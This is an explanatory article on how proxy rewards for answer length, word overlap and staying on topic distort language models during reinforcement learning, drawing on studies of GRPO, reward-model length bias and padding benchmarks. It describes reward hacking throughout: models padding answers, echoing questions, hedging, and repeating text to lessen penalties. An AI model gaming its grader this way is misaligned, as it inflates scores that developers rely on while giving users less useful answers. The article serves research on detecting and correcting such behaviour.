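# How rewards for length, word overlap and staying on topic distort a language model's answers

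## What are the three rewards, and how does training use them?

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes some answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. AI companies use this method late in training, when the model already writes fluent text, to shape how it replies to people.

Developers want answers that are correct, clear and sufficient for the person who asked, but no program can compute that directly, and people who can judge it are slow and expensive. So training usually relies on a *proxy reward*, an easily computed score that stands in for the quality developers want. Three of the easiest to compute are based on the length of an answer, the words it shares with some other text, and how closely it keeps to the topic of the user's message. Rewarding length can lead a model to add unnecessary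 paragraphs. Rewarding shared words can lead it to repeat the question without answering it. If the reward is for staying on topic, the model may hedge or guess when it should have asked the user what they meant.

### Where the score comes from

Researchers call the language model a *policy*, meaning a rule that gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability. In the standard setup, described in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025), the policy receives a prompt and produces a response, and a reward function returns one number for the pair. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest version, in which the episode ends after one response, so the score doesn't depend on anything the user might say next.

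A few lines of code can supply the number if the developer only needs to count words or compare a final figure with the right one. For open-ended answers developers often use a *reward model*. People look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. These picks are the *preference data*, and a network learns from them to give the picked answer the higher score. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, puts the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

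$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

where $r$ is the score. Only the difference between the two scores counts, and the picks come with no reasons attached. If the better answers in the data were nearly always the longer ones too, a network that scores length and a network that scores quality will fit the data about equally well. Lamparth and colleagues make the general point that an irrelevant feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one in preference data, and that a larger sample does not cure this.

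The other common scorer is an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to grade an answer or compare two. It costs much less than a panel of people, but Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, warn that the reward inherits the judge's blind spots.

### One training step

A widely used way to turn scores into an update is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. It is simple enough to follow by hand. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual page for an open-source training library, gives the steps. The current policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the reward function scores each of them. The program then subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

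$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

The result is the answer's *advantage*. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

Suppose the reward is a bare word count and four answers run to 40, 60, 80 and 100 words. The mean is 70, and the advantages come out at about −1.3, −0.4, +0.4 and +1.3. Four answers of 67, 69, 71 and 73 words would get exactly the same advantages, because dividing by the spread throws away the absolute size of the differences. So where the answers in a group are about equally good, even a slight preference for length in the grader can supply most of the training signal. (Users can switch the division off. Hugging Face mentions a different reason for doing so, a possible bias linked to how hard each question is.)

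*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, explains that GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer the same value. If an answer has one useful sentence followed by four paragraphs of padding and still scores above its group's average, the update makes the padding more likely along with the useful sentence. The older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory but requires more answers per prompt. A sample configuration in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* uses 16.

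### How far the policy may drift

Left to chase the reward alone, a policy can end up a long way from the sensible text it started with. The standard protection is a *KL penalty*, a cost that keeps the trained policy close to the model it started from. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a prompt $x$ and answers $y$, with $\pi_0$ the starting model, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

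$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from $\pi_0$. This problem has an exact solution, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines. Write the objective as a sum over answers, add the constraint that probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative for each answer to zero. That leaves $\log \pi(y) = \log \pi_0(y) + r(y)/\beta + \text{constant}$, or

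$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

An answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward / β). *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this formula to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to work in control theory, and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

If two answers start out equally likely and one scores a single point higher, the optimal policy with β at 1 gives the higher scorer about 2.7 times the probability of the other. With β at 0.5 the ratio is about 7.4, and with β at 0.1 it is about 22,000. The smaller β is, the further the reward moves the model from where it started. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on whatever scores highest among the answers the starting model could produce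 at all. The scale of the reward matters just as much. Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

If the reward is the sum of a quality score and a small bonus per word, the new probability has one factor for quality and another for length, because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. When two answers have the same quality score, the longer one becomes more likely relative to the shorter one, whatever the extra words are.

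The KL penalty helps less against padding and hedging than one might hope. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2022) reports that training without the penalty easily reached high rewards but produced text that a language model rated as less natural. A KL penalty is good at preventing that. But padding and hedging are natural text, and the starting model probably writes plenty of both already, so moving towards them adds little to the penalty. Many developers have also stopped using it. Hugging Face sets β to zero by default and calls leaving the term out common practice, citing studies that found it inessential. Those studies concern reasoning models, which mostly train on problems with checkable answers, and it is much less clear that the finding applies to a reward as loose as length.

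### Length, overlap and staying on topic

The simplest length reward gives a higher score to answers with more tokens or characters. Hugging Face uses one as the minimal GRPO example in its online course. That example is teaching material, and Oumi, which makes another training library, labels its own length rewards as toys for demonstration, so neither is evidence of industry practice. They do show how easily a reward can come to depend on length. The function in *GRPO quick start*, an early-2025 example, was supposed to favour replies of about 20 characters, but it lacked a minus sign, so a reply of exactly 20 characters scored 0 and a reply of 500 characters scored 480. One user queried the example in the forum thread *Help understanding GRPO quick start in docs*. Length rewards also have serious uses. For example, *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) uses format and length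 as the reward for mathematical problems when no correct answers are available.

A grader meant to measure something else can also reward length. *Length bias* is a grader's tendency to score an answer by its length, beyond what the content justifies. Developers still worry about it. The judge prompt in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) forbids rewarding "raw length, verbosity, number of examples" or marking down a short answer that is adequate. *AMARIS* (2026), a system that revises grading criteria during training, lists "Length gaming" and "Rubric keyword stuffing" as examples of what its checks should look for.

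The second signal, which can lead to keyword stuffing, is an *overlap score*. It counts the words or phrases that an answer shares with another text, and the choice of text determines which answers score well. An answer scores well against a reference answer if it resembles what an expert wrote, against a keyword list if it mentions the right terms in any context, and against the question itself if it repeats the user's words.

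Word overlap has long been used as a reward. Ramamurthy and colleagues built a library that could train models directly on BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR, standard overlap scores from research on translation and summarisation. Their tasks included answering questions about stories, where overlap with a reference was one of the measures, and writing a sentence that uses every word in a given set. Microsoft still offers all three scores as reward functions in a commercial service for training OpenAI's o4-mini and, by invitation, GPT-5, according to its guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning*. The service also offers a check that gives full marks to any output containing the reference text. OpenAI's *Graders* describes a nearly identical set, which OpenAI is retiring, with the graders used for evaluation scheduled to shut down on 30 November 2026.

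The third signal, an *on-topic reward*, scores how directly a single reply addresses the user's message. *REC-CBM* (2026), a paper on automatically grading short answers and essays, has such a criterion, with a scale from 1 (irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). When the question is why a man might be wearing a dressing gown, the answer that he is a fan of Vince McMahon gets a 1. The accuracy of the answer's reasoning is a separate criterion, so a wrong answer can still get a 3 for relevance.

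In training, the on-topic score is usually part of a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a judge applies. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot used one instance of its Kimi K2 model to score pairs of replies from another, with "Clarity and Relevance" among the criteria. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) includes criteria for directness and for covering every major aspect the prompt implies, including edge cases. A judge that sees only the one reply cannot tell whether asking the user a question would have led to a better answer a turn later.

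### Why a good correlation goes bad

These proxies are reasonable because they are cheap to use and somewhat related to quality. A computer can score millions of answers for length and word overlap for almost nothing, and a judge model that checks whether answers stay on topic is still far cheaper than a person. In ordinary writing, longer answers often contain more information, correct answers tend to share words, and off-topic answers are seldom useful.

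But those correlations come from text by people who were trying to answer the question. Someone who writes three paragraphs on a forum usually has three paragraphs' worth to say, so length is a sign of how much an answer contains. Once training rewards length directly, the policy can write longer answers without adding content, and the correlation may no longer hold. Lamparth and colleagues describe this as a gap between the answers on which developers measure a relation and the answers a policy produces after training on it.

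Wang and colleagues add that a high proxy score tends to go with real quality early in training, but strong optimisation then moves the policy towards kinds of answer that were rare in the grader's own training data, where the score depends mostly on surface features. Padding is also easier to produce than better reasoning. The result is *reward hacking*, in which the proxy reward goes up but the quality it stands for does not. Some researchers reserve the term for cases where quality falls, but the looser sense is more useful for padding, which may leave an answer as correct as before. OpenAI suggests testing for reward hacking by comparing the grader's scores with those of human experts and looking for a model that the grader scores highly and the experts score poorly.

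### Three bad answers to one question

If a user asks how long to roast a chicken, a good reply fits on one line, such as "About 45 minutes per kilo at 190°C, plus 20 minutes." Asking "How much does it weigh?" would also work, because it is a *clarifying question*, one whose answer would change what the model should say.

The padded reply gives the same rule, then adds a paragraph on why roast chicken is a family favourite, another on the many kinds of roasting tin, and a closing paragraph that repeats the rule. *Padding* is text that one could delete without making the answer less correct, clear or sufficient. The paragraph on why roast chicken is a family favourite is padding, though a sentence about letting the bird rest might not be.

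An *echo* repeats the question's words without giving the information asked for, as in "To roast a chicken, you should roast the chicken for as long as a chicken takes to roast."

The *over-cautious answer* explains that roasting times vary with the size of the bird, the oven and the stuffing, and advises the cook to check the packaging and make sure the meat is done. This is true and on topic, but not much use to a cook whose oven is already on. A model can also make the opposite mistake and reply "an hour and a half". By the rule above, that is right for a bird of about 1.5 kilos but some 40 minutes too short for one of 2.5 kilos, and the cook can't tell from the reply that it rests on a guess about the weight.

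## Why do answers grow longer when length is rewarded?

Even a small reward for length can produce replies like the padded one about roast chicken. We can use the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty to calculate how much longer the answers get.

Suppose the lengths of the starting model's answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 tokens and a standard deviation of 40. A developer adds a bonus of 0.005 per token and sets β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, to 0.1. The optimal policy multiplies the old probability of an answer of $L$ tokens by exp(0.005L/0.1), or exp(0.05L). If two answers start out equally likely, the longer one ends up about 5% more likely than the other if it is one token longer, and about 148 times as likely if it is 100 tokens longer.

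For a bonus of $c$ per token, a starting mean of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the new distribution of lengths is

$$p^*(L) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{(L-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{cL}{\beta}\right)$$

Completing the square in $L$ turns this back into a bell curve with the same standard deviation and a mean of $\mu + c\sigma^2/\beta$. In the example, the mean rises by 0.005 × 1,600 / 0.1 = 80 tokens, from 100 to 180. Only about 2% of the starting model's answers were 180 tokens or longer.

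Answers grow longer even with the KL penalty switched on. Raising the mean length by two standard deviations adds 80 tokens, which increases the reward by 0.4 and the penalty by 0.2, for a net gain of 0.2.

The shift also depends on how much the starting model's answers vary in length. With a standard deviation of 80 instead of 40, the shift would be 320 tokens, and a model that always wrote 100 tokens would not change. So a length bonus should distort answers most on prompts where the model sometimes replies with a line and sometimes with a page.

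The 80-token figure is only an illustration, because real answer lengths don't exactly follow a bell curve. They can't fall below zero, and a few answers run very long. If very long answers become less than about 5% rarer with each extra token, the length bonus outweighs the drop in probability, and the optimal policy writes up to whatever limit the developer has set.

### Where the preference comes from

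Developers can end up rewarding length without writing a bonus for it. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) looked for a preference for longer answers in three sets of compared answers. In WebGPT, people chose between long answers to general questions. Stack pairs answers from the technical forum Stack Exchange and counts the one with more upvotes as better. RLCD contains dialogues in which a language model wrote both replies, one of them under a prompt designed to make it worse.

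The longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. These imbalances are mild, and each probably exists partly because some longer answers were better.

The reward models trained on these pairs favored longer answers much more strongly than the raters did. Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt and measured the correlation between length and score within each set of eight. It was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. WebGPT had the strongest correlation but the weakest imbalance toward longer answers, so its reward model can't simply have learned the raters' preference for length.

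Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the gap stayed close to zero, so the model had learned little from them. When it was confident, it mostly favoured the longer answer, and most of its confident mistakes also came from favouring the longer answer. They suggest that a small number of easy, length-biased examples may dominate the training. The WebGPT reward model agreed with the human choice 61.5% of the time, only about six points better than always picking the longer answer.

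Answers did not grow longer when the same researchers optimised against a reward model trained to predict harmlessness. That model's scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, since a short refusal is often harmless. This suggests that the growth in the other runs came from the rewards and not from reinforcement learning in general.

LLM judges can also prefer longer answers, and *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies of this preference. Saito and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 tended to favour the longer of two answers of comparable quality. Chiang and Lee (2024) gave models questions that contained the answer and needed no calculation. Models trained on human feedback calculated anyway and sometimes introduced errors. When GPT-4 graded the answers, it preferred long ones even where the long one was wrong and the short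 one was right.

### The 2023 experiments

Singhal and colleagues then trained policies against their three reward models. They started from versions of Llama-7B, a small open model, that other researchers had already taught to follow instructions, and used PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.04. For comparison they ran PPO again with a reward that ignored everything except length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

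Here $L$ is a target length, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The reward is highest when an answer hits the target and falls as the answer gets shorter or longer than that, so it is gentler than a bonus on every token. A third comparison used no training and took the longest of eight answers from the starting model.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length of the starting model's answers (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
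| Mean length after PPO with the learned reward | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain independent of length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate against the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Mean length, length-only reward | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Win rate, longest of eight | 48% | 57% | 52% |
| Mean length, longest of eight | 141 | 249 | 117 |

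To measure how much of the rise in score was independent of length, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores within each bin before and after training. Improvements other than length would have raised scores among answers of similar length. On WebGPT, the average score rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bins.

The 2% figure is less reliable than it looks, because few WebGPT answers after training were as short as the old ones, so there was little to compare in most length bins. A second run with three times the KL coefficient kept the lengths closer together. The share there was 15.1%, so length still accounted for most of the gain. Stack's results look better, but its answers were already close to the maximum length before training and had little room to grow.

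The win rates are more surprising. A reward based only on length did about as well as one learned from thousands of comparisons. However, the judges were 12 simulated annotators built from OpenAI models of the time, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these may favour length themselves. If they do, both kinds of training could have won by exploiting that bias. But the judges weren't going by length alone, because the longest-of-eight answers on WebGPT and RLCD were longer than those from the length-only policy and still did worse. The experiment doesn't show whether people would have preferred the longer answers.

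The team also tried to stop answers from growing longer. On WebGPT, answers averaged 230 tokens under ordinary PPO. Tripling the KL coefficient cut the average to 120, rescaling the rewards cut it to 128, and excluding very long answers from the updates cut it to 127. These policies won 45%, 49% and 48% of comparisons with ordinary PPO, respectively, so the judges rated the last two about as good as it. But all three still gave longer answers than the starting model. A direct penalty on length prevented the reward from rising on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD it kept the average to 72 tokens, but the policy won only 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO.

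Changing the preference data gave both the best result and some of the worst. The researchers discarded pairs until longer answers were preferred no more often than shorter ones. On Stack, the new policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model, and won 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data was right 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance. On RLCD, reward still had a 0.62 correlation with length after balancing, and the policy won only 44% of comparisons.

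One method that wasn't aimed at length partly worked. It added training pairs that ranked the worse answer to a question above a good answer to a different question. On WebGPT, this cut the correlation between length and reward from 0.72 to 0.35 without reducing accuracy. The policy trained with this reward model wrote 139 tokens on average and roughly tied with ordinary PPO. But answers stayed as long as before on Stack and got longer on RLCD.

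Like PPO, direct preference optimisation made answers longer, though it trains the policy on the compared answers without a separate reward model. Average length rose from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

These models were small by today's standards, and the datasets were the open ones available in 2023. Some newer reward models score shorter answers higher, but answer length still doubled in a 2026 GRPO run.

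### Paying for length on purpose

Some developers include length in the reward, mostly for reasoning models, where the extra text is a *chain of thought*, the working a model writes before its final answer. More working can help with a hard problem, so longer is not necessarily worse.

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, taught two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to imitate a larger model's long reasoning, then trained them on mathematics problems. In the first experiment, a correct answer earned a reward of 1 and length earned nothing, but the reasoning still grew until it hit the limit of about 16,000 tokens. Answers that ran over the limit were cut off, and accuracy fell, in places almost to zero.

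The researchers then tried to control the growth with a reward that depended on length. A correct answer always earned more than a wrong one. Shorter correct answers earned more than longer ones, to discourage waste, while longer wrong answers lost less than shorter ones, to encourage the model to keep working when it hadn't found the solution. This made both length and accuracy steadier. When they reversed the rule for correct answers, so that longer ones earned more, they reported that length "increases explosively".

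With enough training, even the steadier version began to lengthen its working on hard questions by repeating itself. This follows from the rule for wrong answers, since a model that can't solve a problem is penalized less if it writes more, and repetition is about the easiest way to do that. The word "alternatively", which the researchers used as a sign that the model was trying another approach, became less frequent. The pressure to write more was strongest when training accuracy was low, as one would expect if it came from the wrong answers.

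To fix this, they penalised repeated sequences of words. The penalty worked best when they applied it to the repeated words instead of the whole answer, perhaps because this identified more exactly what the model should stop doing. The model's working became shorter and its results on the test problems improved. But a penalty for repeated sequences will not catch a new paragraph on why roast chicken is a family favourite, because none of its sentences has appeared before.

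Yeo and colleagues also found that the model's reasoning grew longer as they reduced the reward for a correct answer relative to a wrong one. They interpreted this as a kind of learned risk aversion, in which the model must be more confident in an answer before it is worth stopping to give it.

### The length term in GRPO

Length earned nothing in the first of those experiments, so the answers must have grown for another reason. They may have grown because more working produced more correct answers. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also found a technical cause in the update rule.

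GRPO averages the update over the tokens in each answer. Leaving out the clipping that limits the size of each step, it maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{A_i}{n_i}\sum_{t}\rho_{i,t}$$

where $G$ is the number of answers in the group, $n_i$ is the length of answer $i$ in tokens, $A_i$ is the advantage that all its tokens share, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the new probability of token $t$ divided by the old one. The trouble comes from dividing by $n_i$.

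Each answer's advantage is divided by its length in tokens. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, each token gets a push of −0.01 in a 100-token answer but only −0.0025 in a 400-token answer, so the update discourages the longer answer less. Among correct answers, a short one gets a stronger push per token than a long one, so the update favours brevity.

Whether answers grow overall should therefore depend on how many are wrong. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) states that training only on correct answers favours shorter text, while training only on wrong ones encourages longer text. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) adds that on a hard set of questions, where most attempts fail, training favours longer answers until the model can solve the majority.

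Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by length or by the standard deviation of the rewards. They compared it with ordinary GRPO on a model of 1.5 billion parameters, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 otherwise. Under both methods, answers grew longer as the reward rose. Under ordinary GRPO, they kept growing after the improvement in reward had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth and produced much shorter wrong answers on the test problems. The paper plots these length results but doesn't give the numbers in its text. A repeat with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters gave similar results.

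The comparison changes two things at once, so it doesn't prove that the division by length was responsible for the whole difference. The arithmetic is hard to argue with, though, and others have seen the pattern it predicts. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that wrong answers were longer than correct ones when its researchers trained a small Qwen model with GRPO. (Hard questions may also call for longer attempts and fail more often, which would produce some of the same pattern.)

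Some PPO code has the same flaw as GRPO. The mathematical definition of PPO does not divide by answer length, but Liu and colleagues found this division in the PPO code of five open-source projects, including Hugging Face's training library. They guess that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every stretch of text has the same length and dividing by it does no harm. One of the five projects is OpenRLHF, which Yeo and colleagues used, so the division may account for part of the growth they saw when they did not reward length.

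There are several ways to remove it. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token counts equally, whichever answer it belongs to. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, lists several other methods that don't divide by length at all. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends Dr. GRPO when a model's answers are getting longer but its accuracy stays the same.

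Switching from GRPO to Dr. GRPO probably won't make a model more capable. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) found no clear gain in performance from the switch in agents that search for information. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues, who claimed that Dr. GRPO shortens answers while keeping accuracy about the same.

All these experiments used tasks whose answers a program can check. The same arithmetic should apply to chat replies scored by a reward model or a judge, where any reply that scores below the group's average is treated like a wrong answer. Training would then penalize each word of a poor 400-word reply less than each word of an equally poor 100-word reply. This is an inference from the formula, and the experiments did not test it.

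### What the added text consists of

Singhal and colleagues print some answers from before and after training. One question is why adults don't roll out of bed. The starting model gives one sentence about muscle memory. After PPO, the reply has seven sentences, on muscle control, the discomfort of moving, the risk of falling, people who like to stay in one position, medical conditions and the medication for them. It ends with the claim that not rolling out of bed is mostly a matter of choice and comfort, which doesn't fit well with the opening claim about muscle control.

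Another question is which of four mixtures a magnet will separate. The starting model chooses paper cups and plastic cups. The trained model correctly chooses iron nails and aluminium nails, then explains why each of the other three won't work. The longer answer is clearly better, but a single example can't show that training for length made it so. Some of the other trained answers stop mid-sentence, presumably because they hit the maximum length.

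Recent commercial models add much the same things. Borisov and colleagues mention that models repeat the question, add general caveats and open with phrases such as "Great question!" Many of the replies they print also contain true but unrequested facts. Asked for the largest planet in the solar system, several models name Jupiter, then add its diameter, its mass and how many Earths would fit inside. Asked for the Git command that shows the state of a working directory, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives it, then describes what the command shows, prints sample output and lists several variations.

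Extra sentences also give a model more chances to be wrong. Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury as the smallest planet, but wrongly added that Pluto has a larger diameter, even though the same reply listed Mercury's diameter as 4,879 km and Pluto's as 2,377 km.

### How much do recent models pad?

To measure padding one needs to know how long the answer had to be. Borisov and colleagues built a benchmark, YapBench, out of 304 English prompts for which a very short reply is enough. For each prompt they wrote the shortest answer they judged correct, clear and sufficient. A reply's score is its excess length in characters:

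$$\text{excess} = \max(0,\; L - B)$$

where $L$ is the length of the reply and $B$ the length of the shortest sufficient answer. For "Who wrote 1984?" that answer is "George Orwell", at 13 characters, so a reply of 150 characters scores 137. Lower is better.

Of the prompts, 60 have little or no content, such as "help", a row of dots or the number 42, and the right reply is a brief acknowledgement or a request to explain. A long reply to one of these also means the model failed to request an explanation. Another 126 prompts ask for a single fact, and 118 ask for one line of code or a single command. The researchers took each model's median excess in each of these three categories and averaged the medians, so that the larger categories wouldn't dominate. They counted only the visible reply, not any separate reasoning.

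Across 76 models, the average excess length per reply ranged from 22.7 characters for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, to 1,427 for GLM-4.5, though the second figure has a wide margin of error. That is a few unnecessary words for GPT-3.5 Turbo and a couple of hundred for GLM-4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 97 excess characters and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 540. The published table only includes models available up to around the end of 2025.

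Averages hide large differences between kinds of prompt. GPT-5 had the least excess on factual questions, at 8.5 characters, but wrote 272.5 too many on prompts with little content. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had an excess of only 42.5 characters on factual questions but 936 on one-line coding tasks. Turning on a reasoning mode raised Qwen-Plus's excess from 267 to 800 characters, lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's from 426 to 215 and barely changed Claude Opus 4.5's. A model that pads one kind of reply may be concise in another, as one would expect if padding were a habit rather than a limit on ability.

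Borisov and colleagues also plotted the scores of 57 models against their release dates and found a weak upward trend. The correlation was 0.21, which means release date would account for only about 4% of the variation between models. With this many models, a correlation that small isn't statistically significant by the usual standard. The result is therefore weak evidence that padding is getting worse, but better evidence that newer models as a group haven't become more concise on these prompts.

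The benchmark doesn't check whether answers are correct, because its designers considered the factual and coding questions too easy to need it. A short wrong answer therefore gets a perfect score. Length-biased rewards are one plausible cause of the padding, but the benchmark can't separate them from other possible causes, because the models are finished products that differ in size, data and training, and the researchers did not vary any of these.

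### Uncertainty as a cause

A model may also write more when it is unsure. Zhang and colleagues (2025), as described by Borisov and colleagues, counted how often models used more words than necessary after being explicitly told to be concise. GPT-4 did so about half the time on some tasks. The wordy answers were correct much less often than the concise ones. They were also associated with signs of uncertainty such as high perplexity, which means that the model assigns the text a low probability. Zhang and colleagues call this behaviour *verbosity compensation*.

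The link between uncertainty and longer answers is a correlation, and difficult questions could produce both. But a reward could strengthen the habit of padding. A model that is uncertain which of three answers is right can mention all three, and a grader that favours length, or only checks whether the right answer appears somewhere in the text, will score the reply well. Yeo and colleagues describe a similar risk aversion, except that the model puts off giving an answer. Even if uncertainty is the original cause, training can reduce or increase the padding.

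### When longer answers are better

Longer answers often say more, and a grader that prefers them for that reason is not making a mistake. Hu and colleagues (2024), whose study Borisov and colleagues also review, split a judge's preference into a part that depends on length and a part that doesn't. They argue that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. If that's right, some of what researchers call length bias is a preference for information, which is what many users want. However, the user who asked for the largest planet wanted one word, not the additional information about Jupiter's diameter.

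The case for length is stronger for reasoning models. Llama-3.1-8B solved over 70% of a standard set of mathematics problems when Yeo and colleagues trained it to imitate long worked solutions, but stayed below 55% when they used short ones. Length was not the only difference, because the long and short solutions came from different teacher models. Still, few researchers would dispute that working through a hard problem takes space, and users don't have to read the working to use the answer.

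Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty may turn a reward for length into a reward for useful detail. The penalty discourages repetitive or broken text, so a policy that has to write longer answers and still sound like the starting model may do best by being more descriptive. As evidence, they report that on RLCD their length-only reward had a win rate of 64% with the penalty and 51% without it.

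The evidence for this is much weaker on the other two datasets. The figures were 56% and 53% on WebGPT, and 59% and 58% on Stack. Each rate comes from about 500 prompts and has a sampling error of roughly two percentage points, so both gaps could be due to chance. On RLCD, the policy without the penalty also wrote much longer answers (163 tokens against 98), and the judges may have disliked those for their length alone.

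The formula for the optimal policy helps predict when the suggestion should hold. A reward that depends only on length changes how often each length occurs, but it doesn't change the relative probabilities of answers of the same length to the same prompt. For a given prompt, the optimal policy's 180-token answers therefore have the same distribution as the starting model's 180-token answers. A length reward will bring out more explanation if the starting model tends to write longer answers when it has more to explain, but if its longer answers are rambling, the reward will produce more rambling and the KL penalty won't prevent it.

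## Can the reward for length be removed without causing a new fault?

Researchers have tried to correct for length when comparing finished models, building the reward model and computing the reward during training. Most of these corrections shorten answers or remove a correlation with length, as intended, but it is much harder to show that nothing else got worse. In a 2026 experiment, a penalty on length shortened a small model's answers by about a sixth, but the model also became more confident and much less accurate on trivia questions.

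### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. If the judge tends to pick longer answers, a wordy model will win more often than it should. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto, 2024) estimates what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been the same length.

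They fit a logistic regression to the judge's choices. In simplified form, the log-odds that the judge prefers the model's answer to prompt $x$ are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + d_x$$

Here $a$ is the general gap in quality between the two models, $\Delta$ is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, $s$ is the standard deviation of those differences, and $d_x$ adjusts for the difficulty of the prompt. The tanh function levels off, so an answer that is already far longer gains little from extra length. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all prompts.

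Suppose a model is as good as the baseline, so $a$ is zero, and $b$ is 0.8. Leaving prompt difficulty aside, the judge will prefer the model's answer about 65% of the time when it is longer than the baseline's by $s$. Setting the length term to zero lowers this to 50%.

*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (DatologyAI, 2026) reports that the adjustment raised AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. It also reports that open models trained on human feedback lost the most from the change.

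Controlling for length can change whether a training run looks successful. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model, with ordinary GRPO and a reward model. The trained model's score on Arena-Hard, where they did not adjust for length, rose from 66.6 to 85.8. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 40.1% to 33.9%, while its answers there grew from 737 tokens to 1,993. The two tests use different prompts, so length may not explain the whole difference between the results.

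The regression cannot separate padding from useful detail. If an answer won because its extra paragraph contained something the user needed, setting the length term to zero removes some of the credit for that paragraph too. The adjustment also only affects how people compare finished models, so a policy trained on a length-biased reward will still write long answers.

### Correcting the reward model

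ODIN, a method by Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), is designed to keep length out of the reward. It gives the reward model two outputs, or heads, on one shared network, and trains them so that the sum of their scores predicts which answer the raters picked. Extra terms in the training objective push the correlation with length as high as possible for one head's scores (the length head) and towards zero for the other's (the quality head). The length head can then account for the raters' preference for longer answers, so the quality head doesn't have to. Developers discard the length head before reinforcement learning and train the policy on the quality head alone.

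A score that has no correlation with length can be unfair to long answers. If the better answers in the data are longer on average, a perfect quality score would also correlate with length. Forcing the correlation to zero then marks down some answers for detail that made them better.

Other researchers correct a reward model after its training. Huang and colleagues (2025) fit a smooth curve to the relation between an answer's length and its score, then subtract the curve from the scores. DatologyAI reports that this raised the average result of 33 reward models by 3.11 points on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score.

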